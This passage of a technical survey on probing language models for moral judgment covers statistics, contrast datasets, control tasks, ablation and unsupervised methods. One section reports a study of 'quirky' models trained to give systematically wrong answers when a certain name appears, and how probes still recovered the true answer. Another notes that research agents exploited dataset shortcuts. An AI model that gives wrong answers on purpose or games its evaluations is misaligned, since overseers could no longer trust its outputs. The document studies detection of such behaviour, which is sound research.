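Suppose again that the probe matches the considered verdict on 120 of 200 divergence items, or 60%. If the items are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 53% to 67%. This excludes 50%, so the researcher might conclude that the probe matches the considered verdict more often than not.

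But items on the same topic are rarely independent. A probe that returns "wrong" for eating pork will probably also return "wrong" for eating veal. Suppose the 200 items come from 10 topics with 20 items each, and the correlation between results on the same topic is 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8, which leaves an effective sample of about 42. The interval is now about 45% to 75%, which includes chance. With so few topics, statisticians would normally use the t-distribution, which widens the interval to about 43% to 77%.

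Adding more items on the same 10 topics would hardly help. With 100 items per topic, the effective sample size would be only 48, and it could never exceed 50 however many items were added. With the same total of 200 items spread over 100 topics, two per topic, the effective sample size would be 167, and the interval would again be about 53 to 67%.

Planning the sample therefore mostly means finding enough topics. A researcher needs about 194 independent items, or about 117 topics with two items each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%. Deliberative polls are too slow to cover that many topics, so experts would probably have to supply most of the considered verdicts, with deliberation as a check on some of them.

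A researcher who doesn't know the correlation within topics can use a sign-flip test, as Xu and Sun (2026) do for a related problem in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. For each topic, she subtracts 50% from the probe's rate of matching the considered verdict. If the probe is equally likely to match either verdict, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Ten topics allow 1,024 combinations of signs, and she counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

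A researcher can claim that a probe is neutral only if the whole interval falls within a margin she chose beforehand. An interval that merely includes 50% isn't enough. For a margin of 45 to 55% and the usual 90% interval, she would need at least 271 independent items, even if the observed rate were exactly 50%.

All these intervals describe uncertainty about the items, not about the probe. Jayabahu's two probes gave opposite results on the same trials, yet each would have had a narrow interval. This is why the test includes the sixth step.

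### Two probes on the same items

A variant of the test can show whether a layer contains both verdicts. The researcher uses all four kinds of item to fit two probes, one to the crowd verdicts and one to the considered verdicts, then compares both probes' directions and their errors on new topics.

The four cells need equal numbers of items so that the two sets of labels are uncorrelated. In a dataset with 900 agreement items and 100 divergence items, each group split equally between the two answers, the two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.8. The probes would learn similar directions even if the model kept the two concepts entirely separate.

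The most informative figure is each probe's AUROC on the divergence items, measured against its own labels. A single direction cannot score above 0.5 for both verdicts, because the two AUROCs add up to 1. If the crowd probe scores 0.9 on crowd verdicts and the considered-verdict probe scores 0.8 on considered verdicts, the two must be using different information. If the crowd probe scores 0.9 and the considered-verdict probe stays near 0.5, the layer probably doesn't hold the considered verdict in a form that a linear probe can use, although more training data might raise the score.

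The angle between the two directions is weaker evidence. Noise in the fitting can make two estimates of the same direction differ, so the researcher should first measure the angle between two crowd probes trained on separate halves of the data.

If the considered probe fails mainly on divergence items, especially those where the crowd is nearly unanimous, it may be partly tracking popular opinion. If it fails equally often on all four kinds of item, it is more likely just inaccurate.

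Xu and colleagues trained separate probes for the five parts of ETHICS and devised a score for conflict between two probes. The score is |p₁ − p₂| × min(k₁, k₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probes' outputs and each probe's confidence k is 2|p − 0.5|. If the crowd probe gives an act a 0.2 probability of being wrong and the considered probe gives it 0.9, the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A researcher could use this score to search a large collection for new divergence items, but people would still need to label the results, because Xu and colleagues found that probes stayed highly confident on material where they were often wrong.

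### The nearest experiments on moral questions

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full design on moral verdicts. In that design, each item has separate labels for the crowd's verdict and the considered verdict, and the probe is trained on items where the two agree and tested on items where they differ.

The closest design is in Shi's *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which also used four cells but crossed different factors. Shi took scenarios from ETHICS, Social Chemistry and Moral Stories, and paired each with one question about whether the act was acceptable given a social rule and another about whether it was acceptable given its effects. Crossing question type with verdict gave four cells of 180 training examples each.

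In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one probe learned to detect the type of question and another learned to detect the verdict. Their scores were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between -0.04 and 0.04. This shows that a balanced design can yield two separate probes. It is weaker evidence that the models store question type and verdict separately, because in balanced data neither probe would become more accurate by using the other factor.

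Both probes were perfectly accurate on held-out benchmark items. On 32 new items that Shi wrote with different phrasing, the question-type probe got only 19 right (59.4%, 95% interval about 42 to 76%), which is compatible with guessing. A simple keyword search scored 75%. When Shi trained the probe without the deontology part of ETHICS and tested it on that part, accuracy was 51.7%, apparently because both types of question there began with nearly the same words. A contrast dataset built from fixed templates could also produce a probe that is accurate on held-out items but fails when the phrasing changes.

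Twenty of the new items formed ten pairs, each with one question about the rule and one about the effects, and the two questions had opposite correct answers. These pairs resemble divergence items, but they contrast two ways of framing a question rather than popular and considered judgment. The benchmark labels also came mostly from crowds.

Xu and Sun give another reason for caution about moral directions. They built steering vectors for utilitarianism and for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows. Each vector was the difference between a model's hidden states when prompted to apply that theory and when prompted only for a decision with reasons. They added the vectors to three models as the models answered moral dilemmas, and another model scored every answer for its use of each theory.

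Asking for a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered its rival's, but the vectors moved both scores by similar amounts, whichever theory they were for. At the lower strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in a fifth to more than half of the cases. The part that distinguished the two vectors made up only 5 to 8% of their squared length (a cosine of about 0.84 to 0.90 between them). Most of the rest reflected a general request to apply some ethical theory.

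The method can separate opposites, because vectors built in the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did have different effects. The problem was that the two ethical instructions were so similar. Someone who built a direction for reflective judgment by asking a model to "think like a careful philosopher" could easily get a direction for ethical talk in general. Xu and Sun recommend comparing any such vector with one built in the same way for the closest alternative, which here would be popular opinion. They point out that Shi's steering experiments lacked this comparison.

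Before training any probes, a researcher can also check whether a model's answers distinguish popular opinion from reflective judgment. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses three separate questions about a dilemma in which someone could report another person. Models are asked whether reporting is morally right, whether people do report, and whether the model would. The second question is about people's behavior rather than their moral opinions, so a contrast dataset would need different wording. The researcher could ask what most people would say about an act, and what they would say after hearing the best arguments on both sides. If a model always gives the same answer to both questions, a probe for the difference is less likely to succeed.

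### Models that give wrong answers on purpose

Factual questions make this kind of test easier because researchers know the right answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counted as correct only if its first digit was one too high. They trained each of eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

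Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. They measured AUROC only on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differed, so a score of 1 meant the probe followed the truth and 0 meant it followed Bob's mistakes. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a probe for Bob's answers and a probe for the truth, and 75% when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. The models evidently still represented the right answer in a form that probes could read, even when they gave the wrong one.

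Results depended heavily on which layer was probed. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did. This rule uses only data of the same kind as the training data, so a researcher could apply it to agreement items without looking at any divergence items.

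These results are encouraging, but the moral test is harder because its training labels fit popular opinion and reflective judgment equally well. Alice's training questions included some that Bob would answer differently, so the labels already separated the truth from Bob's rule. The only remaining ambiguity was between the truth and the model's own output.

The models also learned Bob's mistakes after they had learned the facts, and in most of the experiments this extra training changed the weights only slightly. Popular moral opinion appears throughout the text on which a model first learns language, so it may be much more prominent in the hidden states than Bob's arithmetic. The formula |c|² − |r|² shows what would follow if it is.

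### Learning more than the labels contain

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports experiments with a related aim, in which a GPT-4 model was trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On 22 language tasks, the GPT-4 model typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached when trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that reinforced the strong model's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, training without this term closed only about 10% of the gap.

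Larger models also copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes. In a few cases with the extra term, the strong model's answers matched the correct labels more often than they matched the labels it was trained on. Someone training a moral probe on imperfect labels would hope for this result, and linear probes showed broadly similar patterns.

Four of the 22 tasks came from ETHICS, and their "correct" labels were the crowd's verdicts. A model succeeded by recovering those verdicts from a weak model's poor imitation of them. The experiment had no labels for considered verdicts, so it could not show whether a model would go beyond the crowd. The researchers warned that imitating human judges may be easier for future models than imitating weaker models was for the models they tested.

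Later, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents closed 97% of the gap in five days, using a student model with 4 billion parameters. Human researchers had closed 23% after a week of tuning existing methods. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger production model, the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise.

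The agents could also submit unlimited answers to a program that scored them against the correct labels. Nobody has a comparable set of considered moral verdicts, and repeated scoring against a small one would soon make it useless as a test. The agents also found shortcuts that the dataset makers had missed, such as choosing the most common answer to a problem in a mathematics dataset, which was often right. A contrast dataset would need a hidden portion that nobody uses to develop probes.

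There are theoretical reasons not to expect a general solution. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its model of the problem, training on biased weak labels does not lead to the true target even with unlimited data, and that mixing in a second biased source generally doesn't help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines complementary knowledge, which the student has and its supervisor lacks, as the source of the gains from weak-to-strong training. For a moral probe, that knowledge would have to be a representation of considered judgment already in the model.

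### When models must choose between a value and a style

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the same test structure on models' answers instead of probes. A model saw examples of a user choosing between two AI assistants, and the chosen assistant always had a particular value and a particular superficial trait. For instance, the user might always choose an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that promoted justice and wrote informally. These examples correspond to agreement items, because the value and the trait predict the choices equally well.

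The researchers then swapped the traits. The model had to predict whether the user would choose the assistant that avoided harm and wrote informally or the one that acted justly and wrote formally. Across nine models, the prediction followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model was below 50%. Increasing the number of examples from about five to 40 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family.

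This result is unlikely to be due to chance. The roughly 105,000 answers were not independent, because they came from only 400 combinations of values, traits and settings. But even if all the answers for each combination had been identical, the 95% interval would run only from about 25 to 35%.

The models may not have been making a mistake, since the examples fit both explanations and a user may really care about formal writing. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to follow the underlying value, the rate rose only to 33%, which suggests that ambiguity was not the whole problem. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, partly because their reasoning often focused on the superficial traits. The study's checks with human participants don't show how often people would infer the value from the examples alone, because participants learned in advance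 which value the user preferred or which combinations the options contained.

The nine models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also measures models' predictions, not their hidden states. A model could represent the user's value clearly but base its prediction on the writing style, and a probe might then still find the value. A probe trained on the same ambiguous examples could also follow the style when the model's prediction follows the value, because the training labels wouldn't favor the value over the style.

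## Checking that the direction is moral and that the model uses it

A probe could match the considered verdict on most divergence items by detecting something other than a moral judgment, such as a word in the prompt or how pleasant an act sounds. Even if the probe does detect a moral judgment, the model may not use that judgment when it answers. Researchers vary the material they show the model to find out what the probe's direction represents, and intervene on the hidden states to test whether the model's answers depend on that direction.

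### Whether the probe has only memorized its labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reveals something about the language model or only about the probe. Their probes read each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

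A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's score on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the network learned the random tags almost as well.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language tasks because the best way to solve them is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the control score depends only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own results give some reason to doubt that assumption, since the same linear probe was less selective on ELMo's first layer than on its second, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognize in the first. Still, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),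 a survey of research on how AI models work internally, presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy.

A moral probe may memorize its training labels, because a linear probe on hidden states with thousands of coordinates can perfectly fit almost any labels on 1,000 descriptions. A researcher could build a moral control task by giving each kind of act a random label, so that every theft counts as "acceptable" and every birthday present as "wrong". If a probe trained on these labels did well on new descriptions of thefts and presents, a moral probe's accuracy on familiar kinds of act would be weak evidence that it had found a moral direction.

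The transfer test already guards against a probe that memorizes labels, because its test topics are new. A control task is more useful for deciding whether to replace the linear probe with a more flexible one. It can't distinguish popular opinion from reflective judgment, since a probe for either could be highly selective.

### Moral judgment or judgment of any kind

A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". Part of a model could affect the answer by responding to any of these features. Liga and colleagues separated them with 227 minimal pairs, short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens. In most pairs, one phrase is better by a particular standard.

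| Standard | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
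| None (a thing or situation) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought |

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing their intended categories. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed on which version was better and on whether the standard was moral, non-moral or absent. On a moral rating scale from 0 to 3, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence averaged 0.2.

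Fourteen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters then completed each phrase, once after "is morally" and once after "is". The score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. Liga and colleagues used activation patching to see which parts of a model produced the score. They ran the model on the worse version in a pair but replaced one attention head's output with the output it had produced for the better version. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The resulting change in the score is that head's effect, and the head's share is its effect divided by the sum of all heads' effects.

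In each model, Liga and colleagues had already chosen ten heads that strongly affected answers to a separate set of moral prompts. If these heads were specifically moral, their share should be larger on moral pairs, such as those about mocking a child, than on pairs about prudence or manners, such as those about forgetting a tent. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 across the 14 models (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads therefore matter about equally for both kinds of judgment.

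The heads may not be specific to conduct. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad simply happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence.

The heads are still important for moral answers. Liga and colleagues took 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half labelled acceptable and half unacceptable, and replaced the ten heads' output with its average. This removed 37 to 39% of the difference in score between the two groups in the median model, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. From this experiment alone, a researcher could easily conclude that the heads are a circuit for morality.

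A probe fitted only to right and wrong acts may learn mostly a general direction from bad to good. Liga and colleagues computed one direction from the better and worse versions of the moral pairs and another from the pairs about the four non-moral standards. The cosine between the two directions was 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model. Adding the non-moral direction to the hidden state also made every model judge moral acts more favourably.

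A general good–bad probe could give misleading results on a contrast dataset. For example, it might label eating a deer killed by a car "wrong" because the meal sounds unpleasant, and so appear to follow popular opinion. Researchers can check for this by running the probe on acts that are rude, unwise or ugly but morally harmless. If it labels these acts wrong about as often as it labels eating the deer wrong, they have little reason to think its label for the deer meal reflects a moral judgment.

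Non-moral control items should have the same form as the moral items. Liga and colleagues first compared moral pairs with neutral phrases that had different endings and answer words. In one small model, 442 of the 512 attention heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs. Averaged over all heads, the effect was 2.25 times as large. When the comparison used non-moral pairs with the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs, the ratio fell to 1.03.

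The models also hold specifically moral information. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The risk is the same, but only the version with the child is mainly a moral matter. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. A contrast dataset could use twins too, by changing one detail that matters to careful judges but not to most people.

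### Features that follow a word

Liga and colleagues also looked for moral features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of vectors, called features. It approximates each hidden state h as

h ≈ d₀ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

where d₀ is a constant vector, d₁ to dₘ are the features, and the weights a₁ to aₘ show how active each feature is. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while allowing only a few weights to differ from zero. In the version that Liga and colleagues trained, the network keeps the k largest weights and sets the rest to zero. Nobody has to label any text beforehand. Researchers look afterwards for features that become active on particular kinds of text, and may then name a feature after what those texts have in common.

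Liga and colleagues examined 14 trained sets of features, which they call dictionaries. In each dictionary, 37 to 222 features distinguished moral from neutral prompts, but most of these features responded to the prompt's last word. In one dictionary, their average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally" and 0.001 on neutral prompts with their usual endings. When the researchers swapped the endings, the average fell to 0.007 on the moral prompts and rose to 0.096 on the neutral ones.

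The 227 new pairs gave the same result. With "morally" at the end, phrases about topics such as harvests produced 70 to 99% as much activation as moral phrases, depending on the dictionary. Removing the word cut activation on the moral phrases to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level.

The models may still have features for moral content, because the dictionaries missed most of what changed between the two versions of a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 dictionaries reconstructed that change less accurately, on average, than a guess of no change.

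The same mistake is easy to make with popular and reflective judgment. Suppose a researcher collects hidden states after the phrases "most people would say" and "after careful thought", and computes the direction between the two sets. She should also test the direction on sentences about harvests and weather that begin with the same phrases. If it separates those sentences just as well, it probably captures the difference in wording rather than a difference between two kinds of moral verdict.

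### Moral goodness and other kinds of good

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. They wrote 68 sentences that varied moral goodness and grammar independently, so some described praiseworthy acts in broken English and others described terrible acts in correct English. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05, but the correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.33 for Gemma-2-9B.

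Qwen rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, but gave 9.29 to a correct sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages. Similarly, its ratings of objects' economic value correlated less with retail prices when the objects appeared in sentences about good or bad deeds (0.24) than when it saw the objects alone (0.78).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o mini did not mix the scales in this way, so the problem may be rarer in current models. But even a model that separates the scales in its answers may mix them in its hidden states. Embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn a text into a single vector, still mixed morality with grammar.

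Cho and colleagues then removed or reversed a difference-of-means direction for morality. In Qwen's middle layers, removing it lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Intervening on it also improved the model's other ratings. The correlation between its price ratings and true prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, because the moral direction had been interfering with judgments of price.

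The models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price, so the interference was mostly in one direction, which is reassuring for ordinary moral probes. A probe for *considered* judgment could be more vulnerable, because "careful" and "well argued" are also kinds of praise. A researcher could give the probe bad arguments for kind acts and good arguments for cruel ones, and check that it doesn't score the bad arguments as more considered.

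An ablation that is supposed to affect only moral judgment needs control questions about other kinds of value, as well as a check for general damage to the model. Cho and colleagues included ratings of animals' sizes, which are a sensible check for general damage, but those ratings alone would not have revealed the changes in ratings of grammar and price.

### When a model holds information without using it

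The amount of moral activity inside a model is a poor guide to whether the model uses moral information in its answers. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded active neurons on 54 moral prompts and found that about 5% had descriptions related to ethics. They warn that this small share doesn't show that ethics plays a small role in the answers, and that even a highly active neuron may not affect the answers.

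*Decoded but Unused* (2026) gives a clear example of information that a probe can read from a model but that does not affect the model's verdict. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each of 100 moral dilemmas from the worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They gave both accounts to the base and instruction-tuned chat versions of Gemma-3-4B.

A linear probe distinguished sympathetic from condemning accounts with 92% accuracy in the pretrained model and 97% in the tuned one, but the effect on the models' verdicts differed greatly. Konrad and colleagues measured the gap between each model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as its next word. In the tuned model, the sympathetic account raised this gap by 12.18 on average, and a shift of that size multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by nearly 200,000. In the pretrained model, the average shift was 0.04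 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16).

Konrad and colleagues also compared the direction that separated the two accounts with the direction that raises "Yes" relative to "No". At layer 25, the cosine between them was 0.31 in the tuned model, more than eight times its value in the pretrained one. Ten attention heads accounted for much of the tuned model's shift. Replacing those heads' output with its average reduced the shift by 59%, while doing the same to ten random heads made almost no difference.

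The pretrained model may simply have been bad at answering yes-or-no questions. The base models that Liga and colleagues tested favoured the better act when completing a sentence, so pretrained models can give moral verdicts in a suitable format. The finding is best limited to this question and answer format. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a readable direction may have no effect on a verdict.

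A researcher with separate probes for crowd verdicts and considered verdicts could borrow this method by computing the cosine between each probe's direction and the direction that raises the model's answer "wrong" relative to "acceptable". If only the crowd direction clearly aligns with the answer direction, the model may encode considered judgments without using them in its verdicts. The cosine is only a first check, since Llama-3.1-8B had a peak cosine of 0.25, fairly close to Gemma's, but the sympathetic accounts shifted its answers by only 3.60.

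### Does the probe follow when the context changes?

A probe can predict a model's choices without detecting anything like a preference. If a model prefers mathematical tasks, a probe that detects mathematical text will predict many of its choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early project report, proposes testing for this by changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks. The probe's predictions should follow the change if it detects the model's evaluation of a task, and fail if it only detects what the task is about.

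Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran a fuller version. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, scored how much it favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the model's actual preferences. With a prompt stating that it adored cheese, the model chose tasks about cheese more often, and the probe scored those tasks higher.

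The hardest test used an "evil" persona. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same subjects and had the model process a response that carried out each task. By default, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher.

The wording of the persona prompt alone might have caused this reversal. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on embeddings of the same conversations from a separate text-embedding model. That probe scored harmful tasks lower in both conditions, by 3.23 and 1.01 points, so the text alone doesn't easily explain the reversal. However, the main probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences across tasks.

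The same idea could help separate popular opinion, reflective judgment and the model's own current verdict. Suppose again that most people accept eating factory-farmed pork and careful judges reject it. The table shows how an ideal probe for each concept should respond to a change in the prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Popular opinion | Reflective judgment | Model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
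| In this town, most people condemn eating pork | Changes | Stays the same | May change |
| These pigs lived well and died without pain | Stays the same | Changes | May change |
| The model must play someone who enjoys cruelty | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

This would be a new experiment, and real probes would give less tidy results. For instance, a model might represent the imaginary town's opinions separately from those of people in general. But the test could expose a probe that matches considered verdicts only because the model gives them by default. A text-embedding baseline would be useful here too, since all three additions put new words in the prompt.

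### Questions that invite a "no"

Tests of whether a model uses a direction usually depend on the model's answers, which the wording of the question can distort. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to people and several language models. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often preferred doing nothing to acting. They also tended to answer "no" regardless of how the question was worded.

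404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer no both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases and the pretrained version had neither, which suggests that fine-tuning causes them. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may be less affected.

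Small formatting changes can also matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers.

A model that tends strongly to say "no" would look strict when asked whether acts are acceptable and lenient when asked whether they are wrong. Its answer on pork would match the considered verdict with one question and the crowd verdict with the other. An ablation that only weakened this tendency would then appear to change the model's moral judgment.

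Asking both "Is this wrong?" and "Is this acceptable?" can separate a model's moral verdict from its bias towards answering "no". Let m be the strength of the model's verdict that an act is wrong, and b the strength of its bias. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is m − b for the first question and −m − b for the second. Subtracting the second difference from the first and halving the result gives m, as long as the bias is equally strong for both questions. Konrad and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing two accounts under the same question.

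Omission bias needs a different remedy because it depends on the behavior being judged rather than on the question. If careful judges in a contrast dataset often condemn people for failing to help, a model that excuses inaction will seem to follow popular opinion. The proportion of actions to omissions should therefore be the same in all four cells.

### What an ablation can show

In a simple case, ablation gives different results for the crowd direction, the considered direction and a general good–bad direction. Suppose a model's verdict is 3C + R, where a positive total means "wrong". C is 1 if the crowd calls the act wrong and −1 if it calls it acceptable, and R is defined the same way for careful judges. Suppose also that the layer represents C and R along directions at right angles.

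| Act | C | R | Before ablation | Without the crowd direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog for fun | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Eating factory-farmed pork | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Eating a deer that a car killed | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Taking a dog for a walk | −1 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

Removing the crowd direction would reverse the verdicts on both divergence items and weaken those on the agreement items. Removing a general good–bad direction would pull all four scores towards zero without reversing any of them. Removing the considered direction would change the scores to 3, −3, 3 and −3. Each score would move by 1 but no verdict would flip, so the researcher should compare the sizes of the scores as well as the final answers.

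Shi found a selective effect of this sort with steering. Adding the direction for question type corrected errors on questions about rules and left answers about consequences unchanged, which a general push towards "acceptable" would not do. But without the comparison that Xu and Sun recommend, the effect may be less specific than it looks.

Ablations can also seem to work because they damage the model. Setting a head's output to zero can give later layers a hidden state unlike the ones they normally receive, so Konrad and colleagues used the average output instead. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much change to expect from the intervention alone.

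A failed ablation is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have intervened at the wrong layer. In Gemma-3-27B, the preference probe generalized best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. The early report on that project found that steering changed the model's choices by only about 17 percentage points on pairs of tasks where it had no clear preference. When Gilg and colleagues later steered at layer 23, the chance that the model chose the favoured task went from about 0.01 to 0.99. They had changed more than the layer, but a researcher who stopped after the first result would have badly underestimated the direction's effect on the model's choices.

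The model may also spread the information over several directions. At layer 20 of the tuned Gemma-3-4B, Konrad and colleagues found that removing the single direction from "No" to "Yes" reduced the effect of the sympathetic accounts by only 20%. Removing the four directions that best captured the difference between the accounts reduced it by 76%, while removing random sets of four reduced it by at most 23%.

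The effect of removing a direction or a set of heads can depend on the task used to measure it. When Cho and colleagues removed the direction for economic value, the models' price ratings did not change consistently, probably because those ratings were already so inaccurate. Liga and colleagues found that their ten heads clearly mattered when models answered with words such as "good" and "wrong". When the models chose between options A and B, removing these heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets of ten in only about half of the models.

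To make a failed ablation informative, the researcher can first remove a direction known to affect the same answers and confirm that they change. She can then remove the considered-judgment direction at several layers, along with any other directions that carry the same information. If the answers still barely change and the interval around the effect is narrow, they probably don't depend much on that information in these prompts. The model might still represent considered judgments and use them elsewhere, or start using them after more training. After tuning, for example, Gemma began to use information that a probe could already read in the pretrained version.

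## Finding moral concepts without labels

A supervised probe can learn any prejudice its labellers share. Several methods avoid this by searching for a concept without using labels. They rely instead on rules the concept must obey, or on the assumption that it is prominent inside the model.

### Describing a concept by its relations

Hänni compares using rules to Ramsification, a technique philosophers use to define the new terms in a scientific theory. In a toy example, the theory is that electrons have charge, that things with charge tickle you, and that electrons cause lightning. Someone who has never heard of electrons or charge can define them as whatever makes those sentences true as often as possible.

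When a concept is specified without labels, some contrived definition will usually fit too. Hänni proposes searching only among the features that a trained model has learned, assuming that training mostly produces useful concepts. For truth, two relations might be enough: a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and every statement is clearly true or clearly false. These relations contain far less information than a thousand labels, so if they still pick out truth, Hänni argues, truth must be a very natural concept for the model.

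### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned these two relations into a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Applied to moral questions, it would work like this:

1. Write a set of yes-or-no questions and complete each one twice. "Is it wrong to break a promise to a friend? Yes" and the same question followed by "No" form a contrast pair.
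2. Run both texts through the model and save the hidden state at the last token of each.
3. Average the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. Call the two probabilities for a pair p⁺ (for "Yes") and p⁻ (for "No"), and choose the probe's weights to minimize the average of (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
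5. To answer a new question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and choose "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The third step matters because the texts in a pair differ in their final word as well as in whether they are true. Without the subtraction, a probe that detected the word "Yes" would give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question and have zero loss. Subtracting the averages removes the constant difference between the two words and leaves the differences that vary between questions.

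The first term of the loss enforces consistency by penalizing probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second enforces confidence by pushing one of the two probabilities toward 0. The table shows why the method needs both terms.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
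| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe can't get a low total loss by always outputting 0.5, which satisfies only the consistency term, or by always outputting 0, which satisfies only the confidence term.

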